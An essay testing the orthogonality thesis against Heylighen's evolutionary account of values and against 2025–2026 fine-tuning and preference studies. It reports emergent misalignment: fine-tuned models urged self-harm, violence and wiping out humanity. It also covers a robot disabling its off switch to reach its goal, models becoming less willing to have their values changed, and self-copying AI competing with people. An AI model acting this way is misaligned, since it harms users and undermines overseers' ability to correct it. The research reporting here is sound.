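In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen starts from the fact that a living thing has to keep rebuilding its own parts. A thirsty animal looks for water, while a river that runs dry has no way to seek more. Whatever helps the rebuilding is good for the organism and whatever interrupts it is bad, and Heylighen thinks all values grew out of this distinction.

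An animal killed by a poisonous berry can't learn to avoid it. Evolution has given animals internal stand-ins for natural selection, which Donald Campbell, the founder of evolutionary epistemology, called vicarious selectors. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Selectors that evolved later tend to help animals anticipate consequences further ahead. Pain makes an animal back out of a thorn bush, but an animal that can recognise the bush and imagine the pain won't walk into it.

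Heylighen argues that perception, learning and reasoning all developed in this way, so evolved knowledge was never neutral. A bat's echolocation, for example, distinguishes insects to chase, obstacles to avoid and empty space to fly through.

This explains well why animals have the values they do, but an ability can serve purposes other than the one it evolved for. Eyes helped our ancestors find food, and people now use them to read novels and repair watches. Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, calls orthogonality a human ideal. On this account, people imagine that an agent could adopt any goal because they can pursue goals that seem to have little to do with survival themselves. Bruiger thinks this is true in principle but not in fact, because bodily needs still drive most of what people do. Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible in principle, so Bruiger concedes most of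 it.

### Does every intelligence need values to know what matters?

Heylighen has another argument that covers machines as well as animals. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces

$$30^{60}\approx 4\times10^{88}$$

possible sequences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities than chess. No mind could examine them all before acting, so an intelligent agent has to ignore nearly everything, and Heylighen thinks it needs values to tell it where to look. AI researchers call this difficulty the frame problem.

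He concludes that an agent obsessed with paperclips couldn't be very intelligent. If it tried to remove every obstacle to making them, it would have to consider termites, rust, burrowing rodents and meteorites. Replacing the factory's wooden parts with metal would stop the termites but bring rust, and replacing the metal with concrete would bring concrete rot.

An agent that insisted on finding the best possible plan would indeed never start. But an agent can want only paperclips without insisting on the best plan, just as a chess program can aim to win without examining every possible game. The program can choose which moves to examine by using the rule that a queen is usually worth more than a rook, and keeping queens doesn't have to be one of its final goals. A paperclip-maker could likewise learn to watch for rust and ignore meteorites. To refute the orthogonality thesis, Heylighen would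 have to show that only an agent with many final goals can filter possibilities well. He points out that animals' competing values keep them from pursuing any one value to extremes. This may well make animals more robust, but a planner with a single final goal might learn similar caution from experience.

He also applies the argument to large language models, which learn to predict how human texts continue and are used in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. He thinks they avoid the frame problem by absorbing the values of the people who wrote those texts along with their knowledge. If someone asked such a model how to make as many paperclips as possible, he says, it would never suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible answer. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these models.

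Yet he also says that language models have no drive to survive and no values of their own, only acquired preferences. If so, a system can be highly intelligent without the drive that he says is the source of all inherent values. Its human values come from the text it was trained on, and training it on different text could give it different values.

### A living body as the source of goals

Homeostasis keeps a body's temperature, blood sugar and so on within safe limits. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argued that rational thought depends on this regulation. On a strong version of this view, a living body supplies an agent's first goals, such as food and warmth, and a machine without a living body would have no reason to do anything.

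Bruiger holds that a truly autonomous agent must maintain itself, and that its only final goal is its own existence. This reverses the instrumental convergence thesis. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, but only so that it can fetch the coffee. Bruiger replies that a machine with no stake in its own existence won't protect itself unless someone tells it to let nothing obstruct its goal. A self-maintaining machine would protect itself anyway, and might refuse to fetch the coffee.

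If Bruiger is right, all self-maintaining agents share one final goal, their own existence. People maintain themselves, yet some have starved to death for a political cause. Bruiger accepts that people sometimes pursue goals contrary to their goal as organisms, which is hard to reconcile with his claim. His definition of an agent also leaves out machines that plan well without maintaining themselves. He grants that a chess computer with unlimited resources could cause a catastrophe if people ordered it to improve its play by taking over the internet. He would blame the people, but Bostrom's warning applies whoever is to blame.

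Heylighen doubts that a robot's body could do what a living one does. A robot consists mostly of hard, inert material and needs little except electricity, while an organism depends on a delicate chemical balance. This version of the embodiment argument therefore requires a body that keeps itself alive, not just one with cameras and motors.

### Motivation without a living body

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) accept that an intelligent agent needs motivation but deny that the motivation must come from a living body. They define intelligence by four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. An agent can learn to predict from patterns in symbols alone, but the other three properties require grounding, which connects symbols to something outside them. For example, the word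 "profit" might be grounded for a program that can check a bank account and track how its actions change the balance.

Ma and Narayanan treat survival as one difficult goal among many. Survival takes intelligence because the physical world is complicated and keeps changing, and they argue that a complicated enough digital world could be just as demanding. They imagine a language model on a server that keeps notes in files, writes its own tools and must earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It sells code fixes and small programs, compares what they earn and does more of whatever pays best. A human helper transfers money and gets past websites that block bots, but the model must come up with all the ideas.

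They also answer the objection that every intelligent agent we know of is a living organism, pointing out that this doesn't make life a requirement for intelligence. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) describes human intelligence as a sample of one, so we have to separate what any general intelligence would need from what humans happen to have.

Heylighen partly agrees with Ma and Narayanan, calling today's language models remarkably intelligent although they have no living bodies. All three think an agent needs some way to tell better outcomes from worse ones. They disagree about how freely an outsider can choose an agent's goals. Heylighen thinks a machine with a single imposed goal would lose the flexibility that makes it intelligent, so it needs a large and partly inconsistent set of human values. Ma and Narayanan let the human helper set arbitrary goals, and think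 an uncaring algorithm could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively.

The other disagreement is about how capable a machine could become without a body. Heylighen thinks acquiring new knowledge of the world takes embodied effort that no AI could manage alone. Ma and Narayanan think a digital agent could be intelligent without any physical intuition, though they expect embodiment to produce artificial intelligence first.

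They answer the objection that computers are bodies too by saying that swapping the hardware doesn't change the result of a computation. This goes too far, because, as the altered chess computer showed, it is true only if the new hardware interprets the program in the same way. But they need only one machine on which their agent works, so the mistake does little to weaken their argument.

They seem right that motivation needn't come from metabolism, but they don't show that every goal would suffice. They say the goal has to be complex enough to require intelligence, and a machine rewarded only for keeping a light on might never learn much. An engineer could perhaps solve this by training the machine on a complex goal and then changing the goal, if the machine kept its skill.

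### Retraining a model on the same hardware

Language models provide a rough test of whether skill survives a change of goal. Engineers can fine-tune a model, that is, train it further on a smaller set of examples, and then run it on the same computer as before. This changes the program while keeping the body, here the computer, fixed. If the model acquires a new goal and keeps its skill, that body can combine that level of skill with either goal.

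Jan Betley and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in *Nature* in January 2026. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), Betley's team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on nothing but insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including instructions for users to electrocute themselves, suggestions of violence as a way to make quick money and calls to wipe out humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

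Other teams have found emergent misalignment in other models. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews experiments in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports had a similar effect on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three fine-tuned models each answered 168 prompts from outside their training subject, eight times per prompt. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8 per cent of the time, the financial model 34.5 per cent and the sports model 27.3 per cent.

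Most of these models' answers were still acceptable, so it would be odd to say they wanted to do harm the way a paperclip maximiser wants paperclips. A misaligned model can still refuse a direct request for something harmful.

### Did the models keep their skill?

A model may also give bad advice because it has become less capable. Domingues and colleagues argue that the usual scoring can count this as misalignment, so they measured skill separately. They fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets each, and tested them before and after on science questions, mathematics problems and instruction following. They also used 3,202 test items to look for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy, leaving out items on the same subject as the fine-tuning. For twelve of the datasets, they trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers, and these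 models' behaviour hardly got worse.

If $r$ is how often a model behaves badly in a certain way before fine-tuning and $r'$ is how often it does so afterwards, its score for that behaviour is

$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}.$$

A score of 0 means no change and 1 means the model now always behaves badly. For example, a rise from 20 to 60 per cent gives a score of 0.5. The table shows averages over the thirteen datasets, with changes in percentage points.

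| Model | Misalignment score | Change in skill | Change in share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

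Four models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B) behaved worse after fine-tuning but did very slightly better on the skill tests. This suggests that training can worsen a model's behaviour without making it less able. Ministral lost more skill than any other model, so part of its high score may reflect that loss.

The last column is a reason for caution because Qwen3-8B gave coherent answers much less often after fine-tuning, and the misalignment scores count only coherent answers. A measure of general skill also needs a much wider range of tasks than these three tests cover. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once on each dataset, so we can't tell how much the results would vary between attempts.

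Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. Domingues and colleagues suspect this was because their method adjusted the attention mechanism, which relates parts of a text to each other, in only 16 of the model's 64 layers. If so, another method might have changed its behaviour. The fixed-body claim requires only that a suitable program exist, and one training method's failure to produce one is weak evidence that none exists.

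### New goals or new habits?

Experimenters can move the water to find out whether a rat wants it or is only following a habit. The misalignment scores come from judging what models write in reply to prompts, not from a test like this, so they show that the models' behaviour changed but not that the models acquired a new goal.

The behaviour also varies too much to look like the pursuit of a single goal. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that gave misaligned answers equally often to eight standard questions from Betley's experiment. In 68 per cent of these pairs, the models' scores differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of eight behaviours. The models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged a misalignment rate of zero on the standard questions, but their discrimination score rose to 0.18.

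Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that misalignment varied across questions. They could predict some of this variation from a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may partly bring out tendencies that are already there. Researchers have not settled what causes the misalignment. Some think fine-tuning strengthens a bad character that the model has learned to imitate, while others think the model responds to the intentions that the training data imply, or that the cause lies in the training process.

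If the first explanation is right, Heylighen is only partly right about language models. They would absorb values from human writing, but that writing includes villains as well as decent people, and a little extra training could make a model behave like the villains without removing much of its knowledge. The results also don't fit the idea that a goal is a separate part that an engineer can replace. Training on insecure code changed what GPT-4o wrote about violence and money, which suggests that a model's values are tied to one another even if they are only loosely tied to its skill.

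### Do more capable models have the same values?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compared the preferences of 23 language models. They drew pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked each model which it preferred. They then gave each outcome an average utility and a variance, and chose these numbers so that the following formula predicted the model's choices as well as possible:

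$$P=\Phi(d/s).$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the model prefers the first outcome to the second, $d$ is the first outcome's average utility minus the second's, $s$ is the square root of the sum of their variances, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the parrot has an average utility of 2 and property rights have 1, with both variances at 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time.

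The formula worked better for larger models, which also had fewer circular preferences (below 1 per cent for the largest). Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had utilities that were more alike, and they were more opposed to coercive power and less willing to have their values changed.

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the models converged because they had trained on overlapping text, so the change in values with capability may not be evidence against the orthogonality thesis. Students who study the same textbook more thoroughly will also give more similar answers, including the textbook's mistakes, but a different book would have taught them different answers. The comparison also doesn't test the fixed-body claim, because it is between separate models of different sizes.

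Mazeika and colleagues came closer to such a test when they changed a model's preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly. They report that the change reduced political bias and carried over to new scenarios. This result would support the fixed-body claim only if the model also kept its general skill.

It is also unclear whether forced choices reveal what a model wants. GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though Mazeika and colleagues say it may deny preferring one country's people if asked outright.

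Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences were stable. Someone who prefers a certain holiday to a bicycle should also prefer a better holiday to the bicycle. Ajayi and her co-authors took 100 of the outcomes that Mazeika's team had used, added three worse and three better versions of each, and compared all seven with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passes a comparison if it never chooses a better version less often than a worse one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models passed the following shares of comparisons:

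| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict because a single small dip is enough to fail. Even so, the largest model did worse than the middle one, which suggests that coherence doesn't simply increase with capability. Time to reason mattered more than size, since the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. If a model's preferences depend this much on whether it reasons first, it may not have a settled final goal for training to change.

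### What a history can show about possibility

Experiments like these are most useful for forecasting. If fine-tuning on certain data leads to misaligned answers about three times in ten, an engineer who uses similar data should expect some misaligned answers too. Domingues and colleagues trained only a small add-on to each model and went through each dataset once, so it can take little training to change a model's behaviour a great deal. But they altered finished models, and the no-extra-difficulty reading is about how hard it is to build an agent with an unusual goal in the first place.

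It is much harder to learn from training what is impossible. If a model has 8 billion weights and each takes 16 bits, there are

$$2^{128{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

possible settings, and Domingues and colleagues tried thirteen ways of fine-tuning each model. Even if every attempt to train a clever model with a certain goal had failed, one of the untried settings might still work. A success would be more informative, because a single clever model with the goal would prove that the combination exists. But it would prove this only for that goal and that level of skill, and nobody can yet run the experiment at levels that no model has reached.

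Evolution is a poor guide to what kinds of intelligence are possible. It has produced an enormous number of different bodies, but only the lineages that survived and reproduced remain. We would therefore expect almost every intelligent animal to have a drive to survive, even if intelligence didn't require one.

Heylighen's own predictions about AI depend more on selection than on intelligence. He expects today's systems to be submissive because people select them for being useful. But he warns that if AI agents could copy themselves and evolve, they might develop values that conflict with ours and compete with us for electricity. His argument allows the submissive and competitive systems to be equally intelligent and to run on the same computers.
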